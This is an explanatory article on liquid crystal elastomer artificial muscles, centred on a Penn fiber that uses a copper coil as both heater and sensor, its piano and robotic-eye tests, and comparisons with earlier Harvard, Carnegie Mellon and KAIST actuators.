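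The accounts disagree about what the coil senses. Posch says the researchers used the relationship between resistance and temperature, and TechSpot calls the coil a temperature gauge. The university's statement, in Футуро's translation, says that a precise muscle has to "know" how far it has moved and that the coil tracks changes in resistance as the muscle moves. *กล้ามเนื้อเทียมแบบเส้นใย* (2026), from Thailand's public broadcaster, Thai PBS, links the resistance to the state of the material's movement and adds that the muscle needs no separate position sensor. pressetext's *Künstlicher Muskel weiß immer, was er macht* goes furthest, saying that the feedback indicates the position of whatever the muscle is moving or has gripped.

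Wu's description mentions only the resistance, not whether it changes with temperature or movement, but the properties of copper make temperature more likely. Between 20 and 80 °C, the coil's resistance rises by almost a quarter. Movement could change the resistance only by stretching the wire, and the soft rubber deforms around the wire much more easily than it stretches it. Even if the wire stretched by 0.2%, about as much as copper can without permanent damage, its resistance would change only about as much as it does when the temperature changes by one degree.

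Both descriptions can still be true of a fiber under a constant load. If nothing else changes, a warmer fiber is shorter and each resistance corresponds to a length, so the coil can replace a position sensor.

When the load changes, resistance no longer reliably indicates the fiber's length, because the load stretches the fiber without changing its temperature. With a stiffness of 1 MPa, one more gram would lengthen the example fiber by about 1 mm and turn the eye by 6 degrees, but the resistance would stay on target, so the controller would not correct the error. An opposing fiber of equal stiffness would halve the error, because it also resists the movement. A stiffer rubber would reduce the error further, but a muscle would have to use more of its force to stretch it.

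At a fixed temperature, the fiber behaves like a spring, and the controller sets its resting length. This may be good enough for an eye. Little pushes on an eyeball from outside, so once the team has matched electrical resistance to angle, the match should hold unless friction or the rubber changes. A finger, however, is pushed back as soon as it touches a key. The fiber cannot shorten as far as it would in free air, so it pulls harder, and a higher target makes the finger press harder still. That is useful for playing notes at different volumes, but the electrical resistance alone would not show whether the finger had reached the bottom of the key or met an obstacle halfway.

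Uneven heating causes another error, because the coil gives a single reading for its whole length. The idealised fiber from the earlier table, which loses its order at 50 °C, contracts by 21% at an even 45 °C. If half of it is at 40 °C and the other half at 50 °C, the average temperature and the coil's resistance are the same, but the fiber contracts by 30%. A fiber that passes from a warm, crowded part of a robot's head into cooler air might behave somewhat like this.

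The team could measure how much the load affects a fiber's length by hanging different weights from the fiber while holding the coil at the same resistance each time. The accounts do not report such a test.

The coil could in principle provide a second signal that depends more directly on length. Its inductance, the property by which a coil opposes changes in current, increases when the turns move closer together. For the 740-turn coil in the example, shortening the fiber by 20% would raise the inductance by about a quarter, from roughly 1.4 to 1.7 microhenries. Temperature would have little direct effect on it. A circuit could measure the inductance by adding a small, rapidly alternating signal to the heating current. *Inductance-Based Force Self-Sensing in Fiber-Reinforced Pneumatic Twisted-and-Coiled Actuators* uses inductance to sense force in air-driven muscles. The accounts of the Penn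 fiber mention only resistance.

### The power it takes to hold still

The accounts do not report the fiber's length, thickness, operating temperature or power use. They also give no figures for its strain, stress, force, work density, contraction and relaxation times, or cycle life. The only information on speed is Posch's remark that the muscles are "not exactly a speed demon" and need an efficient way of cooling. Any estimate of the holding power therefore depends on assumptions.

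The example fiber, 1 mm thick and 100 mm long, has a surface of about 314 mm². If each square metre of surface loses 40 watts for every degree above room temperature, as assumed earlier, keeping the fiber 60 °C above the room takes

40 × 0.000314 × 60 ≈ 0.75 watt

The 10 Ω coil would need about 3 volts and a quarter of an ampere for this, which a small battery could easily supply. But the heat loss could easily be different. At 10 watts per square metre per degree, the lower value mentioned earlier, the fiber would need only 0.19 watt. With a fan that raised the figure to 200, it would need 3.8 watts. More airflow lets the fiber relax faster but increases the power needed to hold a position, so designers have to compromise between the two.

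All of the 0.75 watt becomes heat, since a fiber that does not move does no mechanical work. Human muscle also uses energy to hold a load still. A motor can hold a load without power if its gears lock when the load pushes back on them, as many worm gears do.

The fiber uses a lot of power for the force it delivers. At a stress of 0.1 MPa, it pulls with about 0.08 newton and needs about 0.75 watts. Holding one newton, the weight of 100 grams, would take nearly 10 watts. Thinner fibers relax faster but need more power for the same force. Four fibers half as thick pull as hard as the single fiber but have twice its surface area, so they need about 1.5 watts.

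A humanlike face might have 48 such fibers arranged in 24 pairs. If the controller heats one fiber in each pair, the face needs 18 watts to hold an expression. Heating both fibers makes the joints stiffer but doubles the power to 36 watts. A 100-watt-hour battery, about the capacity of the largest laptop batteries, would then last less than three hours.

Getting rid of the heat could be harder than supplying the power. If all 48 heated fibers were inside a closed, roughly spherical head 18 cm across, whose surface loses 10 watts per square metre for each degree above room temperature, the air inside would warm to about 42 °C. The fibers would then need less power to stay at 80 °C, about 23 watts in total, but each would take 20 seconds to cool to 50 °C instead of 9. A fiber could not cool below 42 °C until the rest of the head did, so an LCE that still contracts noticeably at that temperature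 could not fully relax until then.

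## The piano and eye tests

The Penn team tested the fiber in two devices that load it very differently. The fibers in the hand had to produce the right force, while those in the eyes had to reach the right angle and hold it.

### Pressing the keys

The fingers of the 3D-printed hand pressed piano keys with varying force and speed, and sensors under the keys measured the force of each press, according to TechSpot. Thai PBS adds that the fingers pressed one key at a time, stopped, and went on to the next. Sabah says the notes also varied in length.

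The accounts do not report how many fibers moved each finger or where the team attached them. In the simplest arrangement, a fiber runs from the palm past the knuckle to the underside of the finger, and the finger bends when the fiber shortens. A second fiber or a spring on the back of the finger can then lift it off the key.

A muscle in this position has poor leverage. If the fiber pulls 10 mm from the centre of the knuckle and the fingertip is 80 mm away, the fingertip pushes with an eighth of the fiber's force. The 1 mm example fiber, which pulls with about 0.08 newton, would press with the weight of about 1 gram. An ordinary piano key needs roughly 50 grams. The Penn hand must therefore have used stronger or thicker fibers, several fibers per finger, better leverage or much lighter keys, quite possibly those of a toy piano.

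Pressing a key down 10 mm requires the fiber to shorten by only about 1.25 mm, and the example fiber can shorten by 30 mm. A lever in the palm could use some of this spare movement to produce more force.

The sensors under the keys matter because the coil cannot show whether a finger has reached the bottom of a key. They also provide a separate check on the force. The accounts do not report the sensors' readings or whether the controller used them. The result is more useful if the controller used only the coil, because most things a robot touches have no sensors in them.

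How finely the hand could control its touch depends on what Posch's reported 2% accuracy refers to. Once a key has stopped moving, the fiber can hardly shorten any further, and each extra degree adds about 0.004 newton to its pull. If the 2% means an error of 1.2 °C, the example fiber's pull of 0.08 newton would change by 6%, which leaves room for several distinct levels of loudness. If it means an error of 6.3 °C, the pull would change by about 30%, and the hand might manage only soft, medium and loud.

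Pressing a key with more force also doesn't always make the note louder. In a real piano, the key throws a hammer at the string, and the loudness depends on the hammer's speed. A key pressed slowly enough makes no sound, and pressing harder after it has reached the bottom doesn't make the note louder. TechSpot's mention of different speeds matters if it refers to the speed of the key, but it could also mean the pace of the notes. It is unclear from the accounts whether the toy piano used hammers or electronics.

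A heated fiber could press a key quickly. At 12 watts, the example fiber would take about 0.03 second to warm by the 2.5 °C needed to move the key, although the heat takes longer than that to spread from the coil into the rubber.

Releasing a key takes much longer than pressing it. If the fiber is at 80 °C while the finger presses with its full 0.08 newton, the fiber has to cool by more than 20 °C to release the key, which takes about 6 seconds in still air. Five fingers taking turns could then play a little less than one note a second, and several keys would still be down when the next note began. A pianist can easily play several notes a second with one hand.

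The accounts do not report the tempo, tune or number of keys. In Футуро's translation of the university's statement, a finger presses a key, pauses and moves to the next note. It is unclear whether the hand moved sideways along the keyboard or each finger stayed above its own key. Moving sideways would require additional muscles or an arm.

The piano test shows graded force and controlled stops, which are hard for a heat-driven fiber. It does not show fluent playing, and TechSpot says the hand "isn't a skilled pianist". The accounts don't mention a camera, a microphone or a score, so the hand presumably followed a programmed sequence without reading music or listening to what it played.

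### The layout of the eyes

For the second test, the team put two eyeballs on freely rotating ball joints inside 3D-printed shells, according to TechSpot, and attached fibers to turn them. The university's statement says four antagonistic pairs moved the eyes. Only Sabah gives an angle, up to 30 degrees, but it doesn't specify whether that was to each side or across the full range.

None of the accounts settles whether there were four pairs for each eye, or sixteen fibers, or four pairs in total, but two pairs for each eye, or eight fibers, is more likely. The Moroccan news site Alyaoum24, in *عضلات اصطناعية تمنح « الروبو » مهارة العزف على البيانو وتحريك العينين بدقة* (2026), writes that the team used four opposing pairs to move two robotic eyes. This suggests a total, but it is weak evidence because the wording probably comes from the same statement. The geometry is a better argument. One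 pair can turn an eye left and right, and another can turn it up and down, which is enough to point it anywhere within its range. The only other way a ball joint can turn is to twist around the line of sight, so a fourth pair on the same eye would be redundant.

A human eye has six muscles. Four straight ones, the rectus muscles, mainly turn it left, right, up and down. Two oblique muscles mainly twist it around the line of sight and also help move it up and down. When a person tilts their head to one side, the oblique muscles help roll the eyes a few degrees the other way, which keeps the image steadier.

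If the Penn eyes have two pairs of fibers each, they have no equivalent of the oblique muscles. The four fibers around each eyeball would resist a twist, since any twist stretches them, but they could not produce one. This hardly matters for a model eye that only has to look in the right direction. If the eye had a camera inside, the picture would tilt whenever the head tilted, although software could easily correct that.

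Both eyes also have to point at the same thing. For a distant object they can turn by equal amounts, so the same horizontal and vertical commands could in principle serve both. For an object half a metre away, eyes 6 cm apart must each turn inward by about 3.4 degrees. The accounts contain no information on whether the Penn eyes could do this, or how closely their directions matched.

### How two fibers share a joint

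A simple joint shows what each pair has to do. Two of the example fibers pull on opposite sides of the 10 mm pulley. Both are 100 mm long and just taut at 20 °C, and each would shorten by 0.5 mm per degree if nothing held it back.

When the controller heats one fiber, that fiber shortens and turns the pulley, which stretches its cool partner. The more the partner stretches, the harder it pulls back, and the joint stops when the two pulls are equal. For fibers of equal stiffness, this happens when

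x = (c₁ − c₂)/2

where x is how far the rim of the pulley moves, and c₁ and c₂ are the distances the two fibers would shorten if they were free. The position depends on the difference between the two fibers, while the tension in them depends on the sum.

A 30-degree turn moves the rim 5.2 mm. To produce it, the heated fiber needs a free contraction of about 10.5 mm, because half of that goes into stretching its partner and itself. In this example, warming the fiber from 20 to 41 °C is enough. The same principle applies to a real LCE, but it contracts less evenly and would probably have to run hotter.

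This arrangement lets a joint move both ways without a controller driving every muscle at once, which reduces the number of control signals, according to the university's statement. If the team used eight fibers in four pairs, four signals could be enough. Each signal would be a positive or negative number, or zero. A positive value would heat one fiber of the pair, a negative value would heat the other, and zero would let both cool.

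The drawback is that the joint turns back slowly. After the heat is switched off, the first fiber stays short until it cools. At the cooling rate estimated earlier for still air, the example joint would take about 9 seconds to get halfway back to the centre and 29 seconds to come within 3 degrees of it.

A controller can avoid waiting for the first fiber to cool by heating its partner as well. But the first fiber is still pulling, so the partner must get hotter than the first one did to overcome it. The table shows a joint that turns right, returns to the centre, and then turns left and right again, too quickly for either fiber to cool.

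| Position | First fiber | Second fiber | Tension in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, at rest | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 N |
| 30° right | 41 °C | 20 °C | 0.04 N |
| Centre | 41 °C | 41 °C | 0.08 N |
| 30° left | 41 °C | 62 °C | 0.12 N |
| 30° right | 83 °C | 62 °C | 0.21 N |

The last turn would require 83 °C, but the example fiber is already fully contracted at 80 °C. After three turns, the joint has three times the tension it had after the first, and it can't make another turn until the fibers cool.

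Heating both fibers also loses the saving in control signals, because the controller must set two temperatures for each joint instead of one. This makes it hard for a pair of heated fibers to be both simple to control and quick to reverse. The accounts do not report whether the Penn team ever heated both fibers of a pair at the same time.

### Holding a gaze and shifting it

The human eye moves in fast jumps called saccades. A jump of 30 degrees takes about a tenth of a second, and most everyday jumps are smaller and take less time. People make around three a second when they read or look around a room. The nervous system activates one muscle and relaxes the opposing one at almost the same moment, so the eye can turn back just as fast.

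In the example joint, turning 30 degrees away from the centre takes about 3.4 joules of heat. Supplying that heat at 12 watts takes 0.3 second, but the turn would perhaps take closer to a second because the heat has to spread through the rubber. The outward jump would therefore be several times slower than a human saccade, and the return, without help from the partner muscle, would be nearly 300 times slower.

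Thinner fibers would return faster but exert less force. Fibers a tenth as thick would return in about 3 seconds or less. An eyeball on a good ball joint needs very little force to turn, so thin fibers suit an eye better than a finger.

The accounts do not report how fast the Penn eyes moved. A subheading in DeGeurin's article refers to muscles that "dart detached eyeballs", which suggests quick jumps. Posch's remark that the muscles are not especially fast suggests slower movements, which fits the physics better. Футуро describes a series of measured movements, which could be slow or fast.

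In the eye test, the fiber is best suited to holding the gaze still, because the feedback loop replaces lost heat and the load on the eyeball hardly changes. Thai PBS reports that the eyes changed direction and held their position on command. A steady gaze may be more important than a fast one for a robot that looks at a person during a conversation, but eyes that need seconds to turn back would still look odd.

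### What the team plans

Zhang says in the statement that the team has shown it can control these materials precisely and make them work together. Zhang hopes the next stage, combining more of the muscles in one system, will lead to robots that move as subtly and expressively as a human face.

The group also plans to explore using AI and computer vision to coordinate larger systems, but according to the statement, it has to deal with a number of practical problems first. As far as the accounts show, none of this has happened yet. The statement presents robotic faces as a possible use, while Sabah turns this into a prediction by experts that the invention will break new ground there.

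The statement does not explain what the AI would do, but AI has two obvious uses here. It could use a camera to measure where each part of the face actually is, which the coils cannot do when the load changes. Many facial muscles also pull on the same skin, so shortening one moves the places where others attach. A learning system could try different combinations and record which expression each one produces, so nobody would have to work out all the interactions by hand.

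### From a few muscles to dozens

Sung argues in the statement that tendon-like artificial muscles match the shape of biological muscles better than large electromechanical drives do, and could reach the complexity of living things. That depends on heat, wiring and space. The face of 24 pairs described earlier would be a convenient way to test it.

Antagonistic pairs handle one part of the heat problem well. If the air in the head warms to 42 °C, both fibers in a pair contract equally, so the joint does not move. The tension rises, and the example joint's maximum turn to one side falls from about 86 to 54 degrees, which is still more than an eye needs.

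Uneven warmth is worse, because the joint turns by almost 3 degrees if a neighbouring muscle warms one partner by 2 °C more than the other. The loop can correct this only if it also reads the coil of the resting fiber, for example with a current too small to heat it. This is quite feasible but requires measuring all 48 fibers even when only 24 are working.

The total heat depends on how much force the face requires. The earlier estimate of 18 watts assumed that each muscle was one thin fiber pulling with about 0.08 newton. If each muscle instead needed 1 newton to move a silicone skin, it would take 13 such fibers, or more than 600 in the whole face, and holding an expression in a room at 20 °C would require about 230 watts. A closed head could not get rid of that much heat, so the air inside would warm to about 67 °C. At that temperature, the working fibers would need less power, but the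 resting ones would be mostly contracted.

A fan or liquid cooling would help, and so would a stronger material. If the fibers worked at 1 MPa instead of 0.1 MPa, the same force would need a tenth of the rubber and about 23 watts. The missing figure for the Penn fiber's stress is therefore one of the most important for judging the plan.

Wiring becomes difficult well before 600 fibers. Every coil needs two connections, so 48 fibers need 96 wires if each has its own pair. Sharing one return wire cuts the number to 49, but it can distort the temperature readings. With 24 fibers drawing a quarter of an ampere each, the shared wire carries 6 amperes. If its resistance is 0.1 Ω, it loses 0.6 volt, and a circuit that included this loss would overestimate each coil's temperature by about 60 °C. Separate sensing wires would solve the problem but add back many of the wires that sharing removed.

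Engineers could also arrange the connections in a grid, as in many displays. Seven row wires and seven column wires can address 49 fibers if each fiber has a diode to block stray currents. The controller would then heat one row at a time. Because the fibers cool slowly, the gaps would hardly affect them, but each would receive power only a seventh of the time and would need seven times as much during its turn. Fast movements already take about 12 watts per fiber, so they would become hard to power.

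The length of the fibers is a bigger space problem than their thickness. Forty-eight of them side by side would form a strip only about 5 cm wide, though they need gaps so that air can carry off the heat. Moving the corner of the mouth by 10 mm at a strain of 20% requires a fiber at least 50 mm long. If the fiber also has to stretch an equally stiff partner, it loses half of its free contraction and has to be about 100 mm long. Several dozen fibers of that length would have to bend around the eyes and jaw of a human-sized head, and friction would make their position less predictable wherever they rubbed against a guide.

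None of these obstacles rules out an expressive face, and a few well-placed muscles could already add a good deal of expression. But the eye test is an easier place to start, because an eyeball is light and turns freely around a fixed centre, while skin has no such centre and pulls back on every muscle attached to it.

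## Harvard's self-sensing actuator, 2021

More than five years before the Penn announcement, an LCE fiber from Harvard and Boston University held a partial contraction under feedback control while weights hung from it. Kotikian and colleagues ran a core of liquid metal through the rubber and used it as both heater and sensor, much as the Penn team uses its copper coil. The liquid core's signal follows the fiber's length more closely than the coil's does. This earlier result casts doubt on Sung's claim, in the university's statement, that feedback control of this kind was new for LCE actuators.

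### A liquid core in a rubber shell

The metal is an alloy of gallium and indium that is liquid at room temperature. A 3D printer pushed it through the inner channel of a double nozzle while uncured LCE flowed through the outer channel, so the metal formed a continuous core inside a shell of rubber. The flow through the nozzle lined up the rods along the fiber, and ultraviolet light crosslinked the rubber as soon as it came out, which fixed the alignment. At each end the printer slowed to half speed and laid down extra rubber, which sealed the metal in. The extra rubber also disturbed the alignment, so the ends barely contracted when hot and were easier to connect to wires.

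The fiber had an oval cross-section of about 1.3 by 0.9 mm, and the core took up roughly a third of it. A 50 mm length contained 35 milligrams of rubber and, judging by the core's dimensions and density, almost 100 milligrams of metal. The fiber lifted 7.5 grams, which is more than 200 times the weight of the rubber alone, the comparison the paper uses. With the metal included, the ratio is about 56.

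The team heated the fiber by passing a current through the core, up to 9.3 amperes at about half a volt. At the maximum current, the surface reached 179 °C and the fiber shrank to half its length. The rubber has to reach about 127 °C to contract fully, which would make the fiber hazardous to touch. With full power from the start, the fiber reached 90% of its maximum contraction within 10 seconds. The core slowed the fiber's cooling because the metal stores almost as much heat per degree as the rubber around it.

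The fiber did up to 40.7 joules of work per kilogram of rubber in one contraction, or about 44 kJ/m³. This is slightly above the maximum of 40 kJ/m³ for skeletal muscle, but the fiber's figure falls to about 30 kJ/m³ if the volume includes the metal.

### A resistance that follows length

As the fiber shortens, the core becomes shorter and thicker, and both changes lower its resistance. Because the metal's volume stays the same, a core half as long has twice the cross-section, so its resistance falls to a quarter. Heating partly offsets this, because hot metal conducts less well. Kotikian and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula:

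R/R₀ = [1 + α(T − T₀)] × (L/L₀)²

R, T and L are the resistance, temperature and length of the heated fiber. R₀, T₀ and L₀ are their starting values, and α is the fraction by which the metal's resistivity rises per degree.

The team switched fibers on and off 25 times at a low and a high power to see how closely resistance tracked length. The table gives the averages in the "on" state as percentages of the starting values. The third column is calculated for a core whose resistance depends only on length.

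| Power | Measured length | Resistance from length alone | Measured resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 62% | 68% |
| High | 49% | 24% | 35% |

The measured values varied by less than 1%, so a given resistance reliably corresponded to a given length when there was no load. Twenty-five cycles are too few to show much about wear, though. The cycles were also slow, each taking more than four minutes at high power, because the team raised and lowered the current in small steps.

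The liquid core has an advantage over a copper coil when the load changes. Its resistance rises by about 2% when a weight stretches it by 1%, even if the temperature stays the same, so the controller can correct an error that the Penn coil probably wouldn't detect.

The drawback of the liquid core is its tiny resistance. The dimensions and resistivity in the paper imply that 50 mm of it has a resistance of about 0.044 Ω when cold. The 10 cm lead wire soldered to one end would add about 0.02 Ω if it was copper. The team therefore repeated each heating test on the leads alone and subtracted their resistance. Even a change of 0.004 Ω in a connection would look like a 5% change in length.

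Because its resistance is low, the fiber also needs a large current. Holding it at the low-power setting, a contraction of 21%, took about 4.6 amperes. The imagined face with 24 working fibers would need about 110 amperes if each fiber had its own supply, compared with 6 amperes for the example copper coils. The power is similar, but the thick cables and high-current electronics the fibers need would be awkward to fit into a head.

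### Two positions, with and without a load

In the closed-loop test, a computer measured the voltage across the fiber 1,000 times a second and adjusted the current to bring the resistance to a target. It used proportional-integral-derivative control, which adds a derivative part to the rule described for the example Penn fiber. This part responds to how fast the error is changing, so it can reduce the power before the fiber reaches its target.

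When the resistance is above the target, the Harvard fiber is too long, so the controller raises the current. With a copper coil, the controller would lower the current.

The target switched every 20 seconds between 90% and 65% of the fiber's starting resistance, which corresponded to contractions of about 5% and 23%. The larger contraction was a little less than half the fiber's maximum. The Harvard fiber therefore held intermediate positions, though only for 20 seconds at a time.

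The resistance overshot the target by 3.1% and undershot it by 4.5%. If the percentages refer to the target resistance, the 4.5% undershoot corresponds to about 2% of the fiber's length. For a 50 mm fiber contracted by 23%, that is 0.9 mm, or 5 degrees on the 10 mm pulley used in earlier examples. An eye would visibly swing past its target before settling.

The fiber could also follow the targets with up to 4.2 grams hanging from it, and it corrected for the load within 20 seconds. The stress on the rubber was about 0.06 MPa, more than half of what human muscle can sustain. A camera photographed the fiber every two seconds so the team could measure its length without relying on the resistance.

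Even this loop does not control length perfectly, because its target is a resistance. A heavier load stretches the fiber, so the controller has to make it hotter to shorten it again. The hotter metal has a higher resistivity, so the fiber reaches the target resistance at a slightly shorter length than before. If the extra heat raised the resistivity by 5%, the fiber would end up about 2.5% too short. A fiber with a temperature-sensing coil would instead stay too long.

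The team also printed a flat square spiral, which rose into a cone when heated. At the higher of two power settings, the cone was 12.3 mm tall. Under feedback control, the spiral moved between 80% and 60% of its starting resistance, with and without a 4.7-gram weight. The team allowed 60 seconds for each position because the larger structure took longer to cool.

The paper does not give a cycle count for either closed-loop test. The 25 cycles in the table used a preset current without feedback.

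### Was the Penn feedback a first?

In Футуро's Ukrainian translation, Sung says that feedback control of this kind is a first for LCE-based actuators and a necessary step toward using such muscles in robots. "Of this kind" may mean something narrower than feedback control in general, and the English original may have been more specific. It is unclear from the accounts whether the Penn paper discusses the Harvard actuator.

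The claim is wrong if it refers to feedback control of LCEs in general. Wu's description of the Penn control loop applies equally well to the Harvard fiber. Using one conductor as both heater and sensor was not new either.

Harvard was probably not first in the broad sense. *Soft actuators using liquid crystal elastomers with encapsulated liquid metal joule heaters* (Kent, Ford and colleagues, 2020) describes a Carnegie Mellon University actuator with thin channels of liquid metal between two layers of LCE. It contracted by up to 50%. The channels were fragile because a strong current pushes the metal's atoms along until a gap opens. In one early test, a channel failed after reaching only 34 °C. The team addressed this by using several channels side by side, covering them with rubber and reversing the current from time to time.

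The Carnegie Mellon paper's abstract mentions closed-loop control, but the method was fairly simple. The team first ran the actuators to find a threshold for the change in resistance, then used it to decide when each movement should start and end. This feedback works more like a switch at the end of a movement than a controller that holds a position. Harvard therefore has the stronger claim to continuous control around a target, and Carnegie Mellon to using the heater's resistance in a feedback loop at all. Kotikian and colleagues cite the Carnegie Mellon actuator and mention its fragile channels, but not its feedback.

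An even earlier paper, *Smart artificial muscle actuators* by Petsch, Rix and colleagues (2015), has "integrated temperature feedback" in its subtitle. Its abstract describes an LCE with a built-in heater and temperature sensor on deformable plastic wiring. A closed loop also needs a controller that acts on the sensor's reading. In *Digital light processing of liquid crystal elastomers for self-sensing artificial muscles*, for instance, Li, Bai and colleagues used the change in an LCE's optical properties as it warms to sense its state, but presented this only as a step toward feedback control.

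Sung's claim could still be true in a narrower sense, perhaps if it refers to the solid copper coil. Neither liquid-metal actuator had one, and a solid coil cannot leak and can work with much smaller currents. But Kent and colleagues mention an earlier tube-shaped LCE heated by copper wires winding inside it, so the novelty would lie in using the copper for feedback as well. A first for that particular component would be a much smaller claim than a first for LCE actuators.

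The claim is weaker if it rests on the muscle holding several different lengths, which may be what Posch means when he describes the Penn system as having "multistage actuation". The Harvard fiber had already held two lengths, and its controller could in principle have followed any target within the fiber's range. The accounts do not include the number of lengths the Penn fiber held. A longer hold might also count as new, since the Harvard fiber held each length for only 20 seconds, but the accounts give no duration for the Penn fiber.

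The claim is most likely to hold for coordinated muscles. Kotikian and colleagues controlled one fiber or one spiral at a time, with at most a weight pulling against it, whereas the Penn eyes had antagonistic pairs of muscles. The English opening of the university's statement, which Targeted News Service carried on 20 November 2026, lists coordination with other muscles alongside self-sensing and intermediate positions. Sung may have meant the combination of all three.

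This reading also has one possible exception. In *Liquid Crystal Elastomer with Integrated Soft Thermoelectrics for Shape Memory Actuation*, Zadan, Patel and colleagues (2022) used closed-loop control to make an actuator follow a changing position. The actuator has two layers of LCE and a thermoelectric layer, which can pump heat when a current passes through it. If it cools one LCE layer while heating the other, the two behave rather like an antagonistic pair inside a single strip. The Penn team could still be the first to use feedback to control separate LCE muscles around a joint.

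But Sung's remark seems to refer to feedback control of a single muscle, which the Harvard team had demonstrated in 2021, rather than to pairs. In Футуро's translation, it comes directly after the explanation of how the coil keeps a muscle partly contracted, and the antagonistic pairs appear only later, under a new subheading.

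## Two earlier graphene muscle fibers, 2022 and 2023

Two fibers from 2022 and 2023 contained graphene, unlike the Harvard actuator, but lacked its feedback control. The 2022 fiber, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Pusan National University, is an LCE with a trace of graphene, much like CoilLCE without its coil. The 2023 fiber came from Yang's own laboratory at Penn and consists mostly of graphene.

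Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with the atoms arranged in hexagons. Graphite, the material in pencils, is a stack of such sheets. A perfect sheet has a stiffness of about a million MPa, conducts heat and electricity well, and absorbs about 2.3% of the light that hits it.

### Why a trace of graphene strengthens a rubber

In *A single fiber actuator inspired by human muscles* (Fadelli, 2022), Sang Ouk Kim, who led the KAIST work, explains that LCEs are mechanically weak, particularly when contracted, and usually take time to heat. Kim's team expected graphene to help with both problems. The combination was not new. *Graphene–Liquid Crystal Synergy* describes several other LCEs with graphene that respond to near-infrared light.

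The team peeled flakes from graphite foil by applying a voltage to it in a salt solution. The flakes were 1 to 10 micrometres across and fewer than three layers thick. The team mixed them with the LCE ingredients and pushed the warm mixture through a nozzle onto a moving glass plate. The flow lined up the rods and flakes along the fiber, and ultraviolet light then crosslinked the rubber.

The best fiber contained 0.3% graphene by weight. At 0.5%, the flakes clumped, which roughened the surface and disturbed the alignment of the rods.

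So little graphene can make a difference because a flake is nearly 80,000 times as stiff as the plain rubber (12.8 MPa). When the fiber stretches, the rubber stuck to a flake cannot stretch freely and passes part of its load to the flake. Thin flakes take up load well because they have a large surface for their weight. A cubic centimetre of the fiber contains about 3 milligrams of graphene, which would have a surface of roughly 4 square metres if every flake were two layers thick. The liquid crystal rods also cling well to graphene because both contain flat rings of carbon.

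To check that the flakes carried load, the team shone a laser on them and measured the wavelength of the scattered light, which shifts when the carbon mesh stretches. The flakes were under tension in the relaxed fiber, and the tension fell as the fiber contracted.

Flakes can also make a rubber tougher, because a crack has to go around them or pull them out, and both take energy.

Graphene also made the fiber springier. A plain LCE fiber lost 322 kJ/m³ of energy when the team loaded it to 1 MPa at 60 °C and then unloaded it. The graphene fiber lost 3.3 kJ/m³ and returned much closer to its original length. This would help in an antagonistic pair, where a fiber that stays stretched goes slack and leaves the joint loose.

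Plain LCEs weaken when the rods lose their order, so a heavy load can suddenly stretch or snap a fiber just after it contracts. In the KAIST fiber, contraction helps prevent this. A fiber that shortens by 45% becomes about a third thicker, and its flakes tilt out of alignment and touch. They form a continuous network, an effect called percolation, and the fiber gets stiffer between 100 and 110 °C. When it cools and lengthens, the flakes realign and the network breaks apart.

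### Heating with light

The graphene flakes turn light into heat, so the team could make the fiber contract by pointing a near-infrared laser at it. The flakes are a few micrometres apart, and heat crosses that distance in about a tenth of a millisecond, according to the earlier estimate for heat spreading through rubber.

The team hung a 10-gram weight from a bundle of 100 strands and shone the laser on the bundle at 0.8 watt per square centimetre, about eight times the intensity of full sunlight. The surface reached 130 °C, and the bundle contracted by up to 35%. With almost no load, heat alone could shorten the fiber by up to 45%.

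The team reports a response time of 1.25 seconds and a relaxation time of 0.3 second at this intensity, about five times faster than with ordinary heating. These are the times the fiber took to change its length by 10%, not to complete the full movement. More than doubling the intensity cut the response time to half a second, but even stronger light damaged the material.

In another test, the team held fibers stretched by 3% and measured how hard they pulled under the laser. The stress rose from 0.12 MPa with 0.05% graphene to 1.22 MPa with 0.3%. The test does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement, because fibers with more graphene also absorb more light and get hotter.

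The table shows the team's results for strands combined into bundles. In the timed contractions, every bundle pulled against a stress of 1.5 MPa, about 15 times what human muscle can sustain. The work density is the highest the team measured for each number of strands, and the last column is that value divided by the contraction time.

| Strands | Time to contract fully | Work density | Average power |
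|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 s | 439 J/kg | 293 W/kg |
| 10 | 8 s | 650 J/kg | 81 W/kg |
| 100 | 15 s | 522 J/kg | 35 W/kg |

KAIST advertises the fiber as having 17 times the work density of human muscle and 6 times its power density, but the first figure comes from a bundle of 10 strands and the second from a single strand. The bundle of 100 strands delivers less power per kilogram than a human biceps can sustain, even when its cooling time is excluded.

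KAIST's *Revolutionizing strength* (2024) goes further and calls the muscle "17 times stronger" than a human one. The 17 refers to work, although strength normally means force or stress. The article also reports that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry named the fiber one of its top ten emerging technologies of 2023.

The bundles are slow because the outer strands shade the inner ones. Each strand in a larger bundle of 1,000 weighed 0.2 milligram, so it was about 0.07 mm thick if it was 5 cm long. Light crossing such a strand would meet up to 300 layers of graphene, so hardly any of the light would reach the strand behind it. The inner strands then warm up only as heat spreads inward. CoilLCE avoids this problem because each fiber has its own heater.

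The bundle of 1,000 strands lifted a 1-kilogram dumbbell, 5,000 times the bundle's weight. The team used ordinary heat instead of light for this lift and sped up the video tenfold. Single strands bent the fingers of a small artificial hand in less than a second when the team aimed the laser at them. Two strands also moved a 15 mm artificial inchworm across a 5 cm surface in 7 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for a live inchworm.

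Light can drive a muscle without wires, and *Untethered soft actuators for soft standalone robotics* adds that an operator can control the movement by changing the light's wavelength, intensity or polarization. But inside a robot's head, the skin and the other muscles would block the beam. Reaching dozens of fibers would probably require a light guide for each, which would take up as much room as wires.

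### A signal that works like a switch

The graphene network lets the KAIST fiber sense its own contraction. As the fiber contracts, more graphene flakes touch and electricity can flow between them, so the current through the fiber rises up to 10,000-fold. The team recorded this change over 50 cycles.

The signal is large in relative terms but hard to use for control. Most of the change happens around 120 °C, when the fiber is almost fully contracted, so the current is a better indicator of whether the fiber has contracted than of how far. The current is also tiny. At the highest conductivity the team measured, a strand like those in the dumbbell bundle would have a resistance of about 100 billion ohms, compared with 10 ohms for the copper coil in the earlier example. At 10 volts, the strand would carry only a tenth of a nanoampere, and moisture on its surface could easily carry more.

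Under a constant stress of 1.5 MPa, a single strand of the fiber shortened more as the team increased the light, so a steady beam could hold it partly contracted, much as a steady current held the Harvard fiber. But the team used the electrical signal only to monitor the fiber, not to adjust the laser, so a draught or a change of load would have moved the fiber.

### A fiber that bends instead of shortening

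A year later, Yang's group switched to a fiber that used electric charge. Yang explains in Graphene-Info that most soft actuators respond to heat, light, acidity or water, which makes them slow and inefficient.

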